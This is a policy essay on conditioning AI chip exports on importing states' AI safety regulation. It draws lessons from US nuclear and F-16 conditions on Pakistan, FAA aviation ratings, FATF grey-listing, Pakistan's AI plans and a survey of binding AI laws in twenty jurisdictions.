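In 1985 some senators, including John Glenn, wanted to make aid depend on the president certifying that Pakistan neither had a nuclear weapon nor was developing one, which no president could honestly have done. The White House and its supporters got a weaker text, the Pressler Amendment, which required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would reduce the risk of its getting one. Pakistan could have a design, the components and the uranium and still arguably pass, as long as it had not assembled a device. The Solarz Amendment, passed the same year, cut off aid to governments whose agents illegally bought nuclear goods in the United States.

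Reagan certified Pakistan in October 1986, even though intelligence reports described dramatic progress towards a weapon, according to a press article from the time, *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*. In July 1987 customs agents arrested another Pakistani buyer, Arshad Pervez, who wanted beryllium, which is used in bombs, and maraging steel, a strong alloy suited to centrifuges. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) documents the case using government records. In August an American under-secretary told Zia that Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90 percent, which is weapons grade. Zia laughed this off and said Washington would "have to accept my word".

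On 17 December 1987 a jury convicted Pervez. The same day, Reagan certified to Congress that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. In January Reagan formally applied the Solarz Amendment to Pakistan and immediately waived it on national security grounds. Shortly before, the State Department's intelligence bureau had advised that the smuggling network "could not exist" without the Pakistani government's approval, protection and money.

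The president, who needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, also had to decide whether Pakistan had broken the condition. According to the Wilson Center, some officials feared that Pakistan would tell them the truth, because they could then no longer certify its compliance. Zia seems to have understood this. He promised to do nothing that would "embarrass" the administration, and he kept that promise much better than the one about enrichment. Pakistan did not test a weapon in the 1980s, and a test was the one breach Washington could not have overlooked. But Pakistan had other reasons to wait, including India's likely reaction.

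Reagan argued that aid was the best way to dissuade Pakistan from building a bomb. His officials could also point out that the 1979 cut-off had failed. State Department analysts had written in 1981 that "Pakistan will not give up this program", whatever the state of relations. British and Australian diplomats thought that if the aid ended, Pakistan would come to terms with Moscow over Afghanistan. These are decent arguments for keeping the aid, but they do not explain why Washington kept announcing conditions it was unwilling to enforce, which only taught Zia to take later conditions less seriously.

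The size of the penalty was part of the trouble. Jim Leach, a Republican congressman, complained that the Solarz Amendment put the administration so much "on the spot" that a waiver was almost inevitable, and he suggested a partial cut-off instead. Norman Wulf, an arms control official, proposed withholding particular items, such as radar aircraft, until enrichment came down, but somebody wrote "NO" beside the paragraph containing his proposal. A chip supplier could also use smaller penalties, since delaying one shipment is much easier than ending a whole relationship. The supplier might also let somebody else, such as Belfield's inspection agency, decide whether a breach has occurred, although the supplier would still have to act on the finding.

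### The refusal of 1990 and the return of aid

President George H. W. Bush certified Pakistan again on 5 October 1989, eight months after the last Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. He refused to do so a year later. Pakistan may have moved closer to a finished weapon by then, but the United States also needed Pakistan far less. Bush suspended military aid, and the United States stopped delivery of 28 F-16s that Pakistan had bought in 1989, as Grimmett (2008) describes in *U.S. Arms Sales to Pakistan*.

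This penalty did have some effect, if Pakistan's own account is true. *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023) summarises a British diplomatic paper from soon after the Gulf War, which describes a visit to Islamabad by an American official named Bartholomew, who brought three conditions for resuming certification. Pakistani officials told him that they had met two of them by no longer producing highly enriched uranium or turning it into metal. They refused the third, which was to destroy the bomb cores they already had, because of domestic politics. A real cut-off had apparently obtained a freeze that years of warnings had not. But it came after Pakistan had made the cores, so the United States had to ask it to give up weapons, which is much harder for a government than promising not to build them.

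The undelivered F-16s caused lasting resentment because Pakistan had already paid for them. Senator Larry Pressler, for whom the Pressler Amendment is named, told the Senate in June 1995 that the aircraft still had not been delivered. Washington did not agree until 1998 to compensate Pakistan, partly in cash and partly in goods that included surplus wheat. By then Congress had narrowed the amendment to cover only military assistance.

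India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and Pakistan followed within weeks. The United States imposed more sanctions, and did so again after General Pervez Musharraf's coup in 1999, but it had little left to withhold. After the attacks of September 2001, it needed Pakistan's help for another war in Afghanistan. The Federation of American Scientists' *US Arms Sales to Pakistan* reports that the Bush administration waived the bans on arms transfers within weeks. In 2006 Pakistan agreed to buy more than $3.5 billion of American arms, more than any other country that year. The Congressional Research Service observed that the administration was reluctant to criticise Pakistan publicly, even for apparently using arms dealers to get controlled American technology for its nuclear weapons.

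| Period | American response | Pakistan's enrichment programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–1979 | Withheld aircraft, then suspended aid | Bought centrifuge parts abroad and built Kahuta |
| 1980–1990 | Waived one law, certified compliance with another, sold F-16s | Passed 90 percent enrichment by 1987 |
| 1990–1998 | Stopped military aid and 28 F-16s | Stopped making weapons-grade uranium, by Pakistan's account, but kept its bomb cores |
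| 1998–2001 | Added sanctions after the tests and the coup | Had provided material for tested weapons |
| After September 2001 | Waived the sanctions and resumed arms sales | Apparently went on buying controlled technology |

American policy toward Pakistan depended more on the war in Afghanistan than on the uranium enrichment program at Kahuta. A Pakistani official looking back over these years would expect the next punishment to last only until the United States needed something from Pakistan.

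### Covert purchases and Chinese reactors

Pakistan could withstand the penalties partly because it had other sources of technology. It covertly bought much of what it needed for the enrichment plant from companies in Britain, West Germany, Turkey and North America. American diplomats spent years passing on warnings about particular orders. In 1985, for example, they told West Germany that a Pakistani firm was trying to buy aluminium tubes for centrifuges. The West German government replied that the tubes had not been delivered and that it had told its companies they would need a licence.

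Many of these goods also had ordinary uses, which made them hard to control. Tubes made of maraging steel were on international control lists, but plain bars of the steel, like those Pervez wanted, needed a licence only if the exporter had reason to know they were for enrichment. American officials believed that export controls could delay Pakistan's programme and even set it back, but did not expect them to stop it.

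China was the other source, and it sold openly. In 1991 it agreed to build a power reactor at Chashma, which began operating in 2000. When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, it accepted the group's rule against supplying countries without full safeguards, which Pakistan lacks. China had already agreed to build a second Chashma reactor, so that deal fell under the exception for older contracts, and other members accepted this.

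The argument began when China announced a third and a fourth reactor there in 2010. The United States and several other members said that China had not listed them when it joined the group. China answered that an earlier agreement with Pakistan covered the reactors and that they would be open to international inspectors. It built them anyway, and both were running by 2017. It has since built two larger ones at Karachi. China could also point out that the United States had obtained a much broader exemption for India in 2008.

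Inspectors visit the Chinese reactors, and there is little reason to think the reactors contributed to Pakistan's weapons. But they gave Pakistan electricity without its having to offer anything in return, whereas India's reactors ran short of fuel before it negotiated with Washington. In the model's terms, China raised Pakistan's outside option for the same facilities that the supplier group had hoped to use as leverage.

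### The security plan for the new F-16s

In 2006 the Bush administration proposed selling Pakistan up to 36 new F-16s, in a package worth up to $5.1 billion. This time the conditions concerned the aircraft themselves. Members of Congress worried that Pakistan would let China examine them, because the two countries were jointly developing a fighter and Khan's network had already sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

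John Hillen, an assistant secretary of state, described the security plan for the F-16s to the House Committee on International Relations (*Proposed Sale of F-16 Aircraft and Weapons Systems to Pakistan*, 2006). Americans would be present to monitor compliance and would count all the aircraft, weapons and technical documents twice a year. Pakistan would have to keep the F-16s apart from aircraft of other origins, in restricted areas open only to air force staff approved in advance, and nobody could enter alone. Pakistan would need American permission to fly the jets abroad or in exercises with other countries. Its mechanics could replace faulty parts but not repair them. The United States would deliver nothing until the bases met the plan's requirements.

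Tom Lantos, the committee's senior Democrat, still called the plan inadequate. Brad Sherman, another Democrat, objected that however good the security was, hundreds of Pakistani pilots and engineers would come to know the aircraft well, and any of them could meet a Chinese agent.

The first three of the 18 aircraft Pakistan eventually bought were due to arrive in June 2010, almost four years after the hearing. The base checks before delivery gave Pakistan a strong reason to comply at the start. The limit on repairs also gave the United States lasting leverage, because a fighter, unlike an installed AI chip, needs spare parts and expert maintenance as long as it is in use.

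Pakistan complied less consistently once it had the aircraft. In August 2019 Andrea Thompson, a senior State Department official, wrote to the head of Pakistan's air force. She complained that Pakistan had "relocated, maintained and operated" F-16s and American air-to-air missiles at forward bases that the agreement did not cover, according to *USA Reprimands Pakistan for Misusing F-16 Fighter Aircraft* (Singh, 2019), an article for an Indian military think tank. She added that for four years Pakistan had not let the responsible American office assess security weaknesses at its bases, Firstpost reports.

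The letter followed an air battle with India over Kashmir in February 2019, in which Pakistan denied having used F-16s. The letter did not mention the battle, but a person who had seen it told US News that it was a response to concerns about the battle, according to Scroll.in. Governments spread their aircraft out when they expect an attack, so Pakistan had a military reason to move its fighters, and its failure to follow a rule about where to park them during a crisis is unsurprising. Thompson warned that the moves could put the weapons within reach of hostile groups. That risk is serious, but it differs from the transfer to China that Congress had feared.

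The State Department would not discuss the letter or the agreements publicly, The Quint reported, so outsiders cannot tell whether Pakistan later let the inspectors back in. Any penalty was mild, since Washington approved another $450 million of support for the F-16s in 2022.

Even so, the security plan worked better than the nuclear conditions. The United States could tell which bases the aircraft were using, Pakistan accepted close supervision in order to get the aircraft, and the known breaches concerned access and location. Conditions against diverting chips resemble the security plan quite closely. A promise to regulate AI developers would be more like the five percent limit on enrichment, which depended on what Pakistan did in its own facilities with its own staff.

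### Pakistan's AI plans

Pakistan's AI industry is small, and it needs American permission for the best chips. US export rules put Pakistan in country group D, partly because of concerns about missiles, and the 2023 chip rules require a licence to send advanced chips to countries with that designation. Many Pakistani companies linked to nuclear and missile work are also on an American list of restricted buyers, whereas Indian data centres face neither restriction.

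The government's AI ambitions far exceed what its stock of chips can support. The national AI policy that the cabinet approved in July 2025 aims to train a million people by 2030 and finance start-ups. It mostly covers skills, investment and public services, and contains little that would require developers to test their models. In May 2025, the finance ministry set aside 2,000 megawatts of electricity for Bitcoin mining and AI data centres, enough to run two million H100-class chips at about one kilowatt each.

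Actual construction is more modest. On 24 July 2026, Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif opened Sky47 Karakoram One in Islamabad, the country's largest data centre and AI cloud facility, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan inaugurates largest domestic AI data facility* (2026). The report does not give the type or number of the facility's chips. *PM Shehbaz Launches Pakistan's First AI-Ready Data Center Campus* (Bilal, 2026) calls it "AI-ready", which means that a building has enough power and cooling for AI chips, whether or not they are installed. At another site, Data Vault, engineers were still installing the cooling system that July and would add the AI chips afterwards, according to Express News' *پاکستان کے اے آئی ڈیٹا والٹ میں جدید کولنگ نظام* (2026).

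Chinese companies are involved in many of the other plans. In August 2026, the province of Punjab announced wider cooperation with Huawei and a plan for a "data lake", a large shared store of government data (The Express Tribune's *Punjab, Huawei to expand AI cooperation* (2026)). Sindh, the province that includes Karachi, turned to Huawei for help with AI in October (The Express Tribune's *Sindh taps Huawei to build an AI-powered future* (2026)). It has also agreed to plan an AI-ready data centre with CMPak, China Mobile's local subsidiary (the Pakistan Press Foundation's *Sindh government partners with CMPak for AI-ready data centre in Karachi*). On 15 October it signed a memorandum with a Beijing company on "green" data centres and digital services (China Economic Net's *Chinese firm signs deal on data centres, digital services with Pakistan* (2026)). A memorandum does not commit anyone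 to deliver processors, and Huawei has struggled to supply even small foreign orders.

Pakistan needs few enough chips that Huawei could meet a good part of the demand with a sale like the 2,000 or so chips it offered Egypt. American chips would probably still be better and easier to use, and Pakistan could try to use a Chinese offer to get a better American one, as Egypt seems to have done. A modest safety condition might work, since Pakistan has reformed its aviation and money-laundering rules under foreign pressure, but a demanding one would give it another reason to buy from China.

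Breaches are more likely to go unpunished, as Pakistan's did in the 1980s, in countries with far more chips. American companies are building large data centres in the UAE, and the US government wants Emirati investment in the United States. If an inspector reported that the UAE had stopped testing its models, cutting off its chips would also hurt Microsoft, so the president would have a strong incentive to ask for another year of evidence.

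## Whether outside pressure can improve a state's safety oversight

Nuclear and missile suppliers mostly asked other states not to build something. A condition on AI safety would require a government to run a competent regulator for years, which is harder. Foreign authorities have demanded this in aviation and banking, and Trager and colleagues modelled their certification scheme partly on those authorities' audits. In both fields, the authorities withhold access to markets and finance, not technology. They have steadier leverage than a chip supplier because an airline needs continuing permission to fly, whereas chips keep working after delivery.

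### How the United States rates foreign aviation regulators

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says that before the US Department of Transportation gives a foreign airline a permit, the department asks the FAA whether the airline's home regulator can supervise the airline properly. The FAA judges only the regulator, using the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, rather than American rules.

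The assessment covers eight elements listed in the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, including the country's aviation law, how it trains its inspectors, how it licenses and monitors airlines, and whether it gets safety problems fixed. Assessors normally visit the country with a standard checklist, but the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013) also lets them rely on other trustworthy evidence.

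A country that meets the standards is in Category 1, and one that does not is in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country cannot add flights to the United States or carry the flight codes of U.S. airlines, which help them sell seats. They can keep their existing flights, as the Flight Safety Foundation notes in the case of Costa Rica's downgrade.

In January 2014, the FAA lowered India's aviation safety rating from Category 1, which India had held since 1997. The FAA had raised 31 findings in September 2013, according to a minister's answer in the Lok Sabha's *Safety Audit of DGCA by FAA* (2014), though the American account dates the audit to December 2012. India had dealt with 24 of the findings by December 2013, so the threat of a downgrade was probably already having an effect. The milder pressure of years of consultation, described in Pillsbury's *India's Aviation Safety Rating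 Downgrade*, had achieved less.

By August 2014 only one finding was still open. India had too few flight operations inspectors, the specialists who check how airlines fly their aircraft. The government had approved 75 permanent posts and appointed 35 people, but only 14 had started work. It had also given itself special permission to skip the usual civil-service recruitment and hired six more inspectors on one-year contracts, which brought the number working to 20.

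The FAA's team returned in December 2014 and raised 12 more findings, according to the Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Monthly Summary for the Month of March, 2015* (2015). Hiring was still incomplete, some inspectors lacked training on particular aircraft, and checks on flying schools and foreign repair companies needed improvement. TTG Asia's *FAA upgrades India's rating following safety improvements* reports that India also made companies go through certification again. The United States restored India's Category 1 rating on 8 April 2015, after final talks at the end of March, according to the US Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Foxx Announces Improved Aviation Safety Rating for India* (2015).

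India's airlines spent 14 months under the FAA restrictions, and recruitment was the main obstacle throughout, according to AIN's *FAA Restores India's Safety Ranking* (2015). The government could rewrite procedures within weeks, but it had to compete with airlines for experienced staff. An AI regulator would likewise have to compete with AI companies. India already had a working regulator and only had to enlarge it. Recovery can take much longer. The FAA downgraded Thailand in December 2015 and did not restore its rating until April 2025.

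A restored rating is good evidence of a better-staffed regulator but weaker evidence of safer flights. Suppose a country's airlines make 500,000 flights a year and have one fatal crash per million flights, or about five crashes in a decade. If better oversight halved the risk, they would have two or three, but chance alone could easily produce that difference. AI catastrophes would be rarer still, so a chip supplier would also have to judge a regulator by its work rather than by the number of disasters.

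### Pakistan's airlines after 2020

In May 2020 a plane flown by Pakistan's state carrier, Pakistan International Airlines (PIA), crashed in Karachi, killing 97 of the people on board. A month later the aviation minister told parliament that 262 of the country's 860 pilots had doubtful licences, because other people had apparently sat their exams. The European Union's aviation safety agency suspended PIA's flights from 1 July, and Britain did the same. The United States withdrew PIA's permission for charter flights and put Pakistan in Category 2, its rating for countries whose aviation oversight doesn't meet international safety standards.

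The minister's figure was far too high. The regulator cleared most of the 262 pilots, but by then foreign authorities had stopped trusting the regulator. ICAO withdrew its serious concern about Pakistani licensing in January 2022, but the European suspension lasted until November 2024, when the European agency said it had regained enough confidence in Pakistan's oversight. Britain lifted its restrictions in July 2025. Pakistan had meanwhile passed laws to separate the regulator from the running of airports, which removed an obvious conflict of interest.

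PIA waited almost three years for access to the European market after its regulator had satisfied ICAO on licensing. The European agency had good reason to want evidence that the changes would last, but Pakistan got no prompt reward for meeting the international standard. A chip supplier that based its final decision on a general feeling of confidence would give importers the same uncertainty.

### Pakistan and the money-laundering list

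The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Assessors rate each country's technical compliance with 40 recommendations, which mostly concern whether the right laws and institutions exist. They also try to measure real compliance by separately rating the country's effectiveness against 11 goals, such as convicting people who finance terrorism.

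FATF can place a country with serious weaknesses under increased monitoring, known as the grey list. The government then agrees to an action plan with deadlines. The listing makes banks more cautious, although it is not a formal sanction. When FATF gave Pakistan until June 2020 to finish its reforms, Global Trade Review's *Pakistan trade under pressure after terrorist financing warnings* described growing risks for banks that financed the country's trade. A government that failed to complete its plan could be moved to a harsher list, whose members face extra checks on their transactions.

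Pakistan joined the grey list in June 2018. FATF's *Improving Global AML/CFT Compliance* (2018) sets out a plan with ten areas of work, including controls on cash couriers and penalties for people who finance terrorism. Most required Pakistan to demonstrate a result. For example, Pakistan had to show that its authorities were using its law for freezing terrorists' assets, as well as having the law in place. FATF added a second plan in June 2021, and the two contained 34 action items in total.

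Pakistan's parliament amended ten acts between February and September 2020 (Shehzad, 2020). The opposition controlled the upper house, so the government called a joint sitting of both houses to pass the last three bills, on money laundering, terrorism and religious endowments. They passed by 200 votes to 190 (South Asia Terrorism Portal, *Government passed three bills through joint session of parliament*). Opponents called them "black laws" and said the government was enacting them on the pretext of satisfying FATF (Arab News, *Pakistan passes new laws in push to be removed*, 2020).

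Pakistan's formal ratings improved sharply. In August 2019, assessors rated it compliant or largely compliant with 10 of FATF's 40 recommendations. By July 2022 the number had risen to 38, according to FATF's *Pakistan's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* (2022). But the later figure comes from the *4th Follow-Up Report Mutual Evaluation of Pakistan* (2022) by the APG, FATF's partner body for Asia and the Pacific, and that report states that it did not analyse effectiveness. In the last full assessment of effectiveness, in 2019, Pakistan scored "low" on 10 of the 11 goals and "moderate" on the other, according to FATF's *Pakistan's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2019).

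One of the new laws initially made matters worse. Pakistan's 2020 act on helping foreign investigators required officials to notify the subject of a request before approving it, which could have given a suspect time to move the money. The APG lowered Pakistan's rating on the relevant recommendation from partially compliant to non-compliant, whereas an assessor who checked only whether a law had passed would have raised it. Parliament removed the requirement in July 2021.

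There is also evidence that Pakistan enforced the rules. Before the reforms, it had obtained only 49 convictions in Punjab and nine in the rest of the country, according to The Wire. In February 2020, days before a FATF meeting, a Pakistani court imprisoned Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, for financing terrorism. By early 2022, the tax authority had carried out 467 full inspections and 412 narrower ones of businesses such as estate agents and jewellers. Supervision of lawyers had barely begun. Officials had confirmed that 130 of the country's about 187,000 registered lawyers offered services that the rules covered, but they were still surveying most of the profession.

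A FATF delegation visited Pakistan in late August 2022 to check the work, according to the Basel Institute on Governance, and FATF (2022) ended the monitoring that October. Hudson Institute's *FATF's Grey List Suits Pakistan's Jihadi Ambitions* had predicted that Pakistan would leave the list after "a spate of superficial measures", because its leaders did not want to shut down the militant groups completely. The Cipher Brief's *The Next FATF Test* argues that Pakistan still has reasons to tolerate militants who target India. Both are opinion pieces, and neither gives good reason to discount the imprisonment of a man as prominent as Saeed, though a government can jail a leader and leave his organisation largely intact.

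Pakistan's record before then gives better grounds for doubt. Capital FM (2026) reports that it had already been on the list from February 2008 to June 2010 and from February 2012 to February 2015. Counting the last period, Pakistan spent about two-thirds of the years from 2008 to 2022 under monitoring. Either its earlier reforms faded once the pressure stopped, or they were never as thorough as they looked. In October 2025, FATF's president warned that leaving the list did not make a country "bulletproof", amid reports that the militant group Jaish-e-Mohammed was raising money through digital wallets, according to News On AIR's *FATF Warns Pakistan* (2025). News On AIR belongs to India's state broadcaster, which has an interest in the story.

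This time Pakistan at least built permanent institutions. It set up special units in its tax and anti-corruption agencies and later turned its FATF secretariat into an authority, according to *Pakistan's FATF story* in Dawn. But the same article says that Pakistan and other listed countries used the standards as an excuse to suppress charities and critics. FATF removed Nicaragua from the list on the same day as Pakistan, even though it was "strongly concerned" that Nicaragua might be misusing the standards against non-profit organisations. If AI safety rules let a government block dangerous models, it could similarly abuse that power to block models that criticise it.

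### Why governments responded

Pakistan deceived Washington about uranium enrichment for a decade but passed the laws FATF required within a few years. Much of the difference came from how each penalty worked. Stopping US aid to Pakistan in the 1980s would have endangered the war in Afghanistan, whereas FATF could keep Pakistan on a list of troubled financial systems with little harm to FATF's members. Honest bank supervision also threatened Pakistan's security far less than giving up a bomb.

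With the starting values of the simple model of compliance, a cut-off costs a cheating state 4 and the expected penalty is 1.2. The FAA and FATF take away only part of the value of access, but they do it fairly reliably. Suppose the loss is 2 instead of 4, punishment is certain once assessors find a breach (s = 1), and regular audits raise the chance of detection to 0.9. The expected penalty is then

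0.9 × 1 × 2 = 1.8,

half as much again as before, so a chip supplier that reliably delayed shipments could deter more cheating than one that threatened a complete cut-off nobody expected.

Pakistan had other reasons to reform. Its $6 billion loan programme with the International Monetary Fund in 2019 included progress with FATF. Friendly governments also softened the threat. According to the Hudson Institute, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia and the UAE worried about how financial sanctions would affect Pakistanis.

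The table compares four features that made the aviation and finance conditions workable with the position of AI.

| Feature | Aviation | Money laundering | AI and chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agreed standard | ICAO standards | FATF's 40 recommendations | None for developing models safely |
| A checkable list | Eight elements, 31 findings for India | 34 action items for Pakistan | Feasible for laws, staff and powers, but not yet for the quality of tests |
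| A quick reward | 14 months for India, over four years for PIA in Europe | Just over four years for Pakistan | Possible with the next shipment, if the supplier's terms last |
| One rule for many states | All countries whose airlines fly to the United States or share codes with its airlines | More than 200 jurisdictions | Terms differ from country to country |

Treating many states alike made the demands easier to accept. When Pakistan left the grey list in October 2022, about twenty other places were still under the same monitoring, including the UAE, Türkiye and the Cayman Islands, according to the Security Bureau (2022) of Hong Kong. FATF also assesses its powerful members, and in 2016 it rated the United States non-compliant on identifying who really owns companies. An Indian minister could justify hiring inspectors to meet ICAO's standards by pointing out that India had helped to make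 them. That justification would not be available for a safety standard that the United States had written for chip buyers and did not apply at home.

A chip supplier is most likely to match aviation on the speed of the reward. It could approve the next 10,000 chips on the day a country passed its assessment, while Pakistan International Airlines needed time to win back passengers. But the offer would have to stay open for the months or years a government needs to hire inspectors, and American chip policy has rarely stayed the same for that long.

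### Binding AI rules in twenty middle powers

The FAA and FATF both began rating countries after governments had agreed on standards, almost fifty years after in the case of aviation. Governments have agreed on very little AI law. By 30 July 2026, the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied had 85 binding provisions on general-purpose AI in total. The European Union had 26, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and South Korea 8. Ten jurisdictions had none of their own, although EU law applies directly in two of them, France and Germany.

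Even these totals overstate how much law applies to developers. All 12 British provisions are in laws on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on a company that provides a general-purpose model. Brazil's provisions cover crimes, elections and the courts' own use of AI. Only the European Union and South Korea have binding, economy-wide rules that require providers to assess the risks of their models.

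Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about whether South Korea, like the European Union, requires developers to evaluate models. They conclude that only the European Union imposes a binding duty to do so, but they count Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 AI law as such a duty in their detailed analysis. If that law counts, two of the twenty jurisdictions require evaluations.

The European Union and South Korea differ on which models need special rules. The European Union presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. South Korea sets the threshold at 10^26, and the model must also be among the most advanced and pose a severe enough risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore face the European duties but not the Korean ones. If a chip supplier required only "rules on high-risk models",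 each buyer could decide which models those rules covered.

Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, but most name a kind of test without saying what result would count as a pass. Only two ask for tests of human uplift, which measure how much a model helps a person do something they could not otherwise do, such as make a weapon. Ninety of the provisions let organisations assess themselves, so a regulator could meet those requirements by filing a developer's own report. Only thirty provide for an independent assessor.

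Judging a regulator by whether its rules are legally binding can also underestimate what it achieves. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but an expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". In the UAE, a bank that ignored the central bank's guidance on AI would risk its licence. If a supplier insisted on a statute, both countries would fail its test, even though their guidance may influence companies more than a statute that nobody enforces. To measure this influence, assessors would have to ask companies what they had changed, as FATF assessors do when they judge effectiveness.

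### What a chip supplier could cite

As of the end of July 2026, there was no agreed standard for developing general-purpose AI safely. The only binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, contains no duties specific to general-purpose models. The most detailed rules are in the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice, but they bind only the companies that sign it. European standards bodies had not yet produced a formal standard for such models. The US government would probably be reluctant to make chip buyers follow a European code anyway.

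A supplier could still adapt the FAA's method to judge the regulator. Assessors could check whether an AI law exists, who enforces it, how many qualified staff the regulator has and whether it can stop a release. Of the eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI, only the European Union has given that body the power to act on its findings. Assessors would find it much harder to check the regulator's technical judgements, because they would have no equivalent of ICAO's rules for operating aircraft.

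Incident reporting is more promising. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has published a definition of a serious AI incident and a reporting framework with 29 criteria. According to Schwab and colleagues, a working duty to report specifies who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due, and what happens to an organisation that fails to report. An assessor could check each of these in an afternoon. Yet of the 27 reporting provisions in the twenty jurisdictions, only three set both a deadline and a penalty. Two are European, and the third covers Brazil's courts, which have 72 hours to report.

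Brazil would be a sensible place to try such a condition. It is one of the five countries for which the BIS rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips, with an exemption for American companies, and its legislature has had a broad AI bill before it for more than three years. The bill already includes duties to report serious incidents, though a regulator would set the reporting deadline later. Offering easier licences might help the bill pass. Brazil would then have to hire people who could investigate the reports, and India's experience suggests this would take longer than changing the law.
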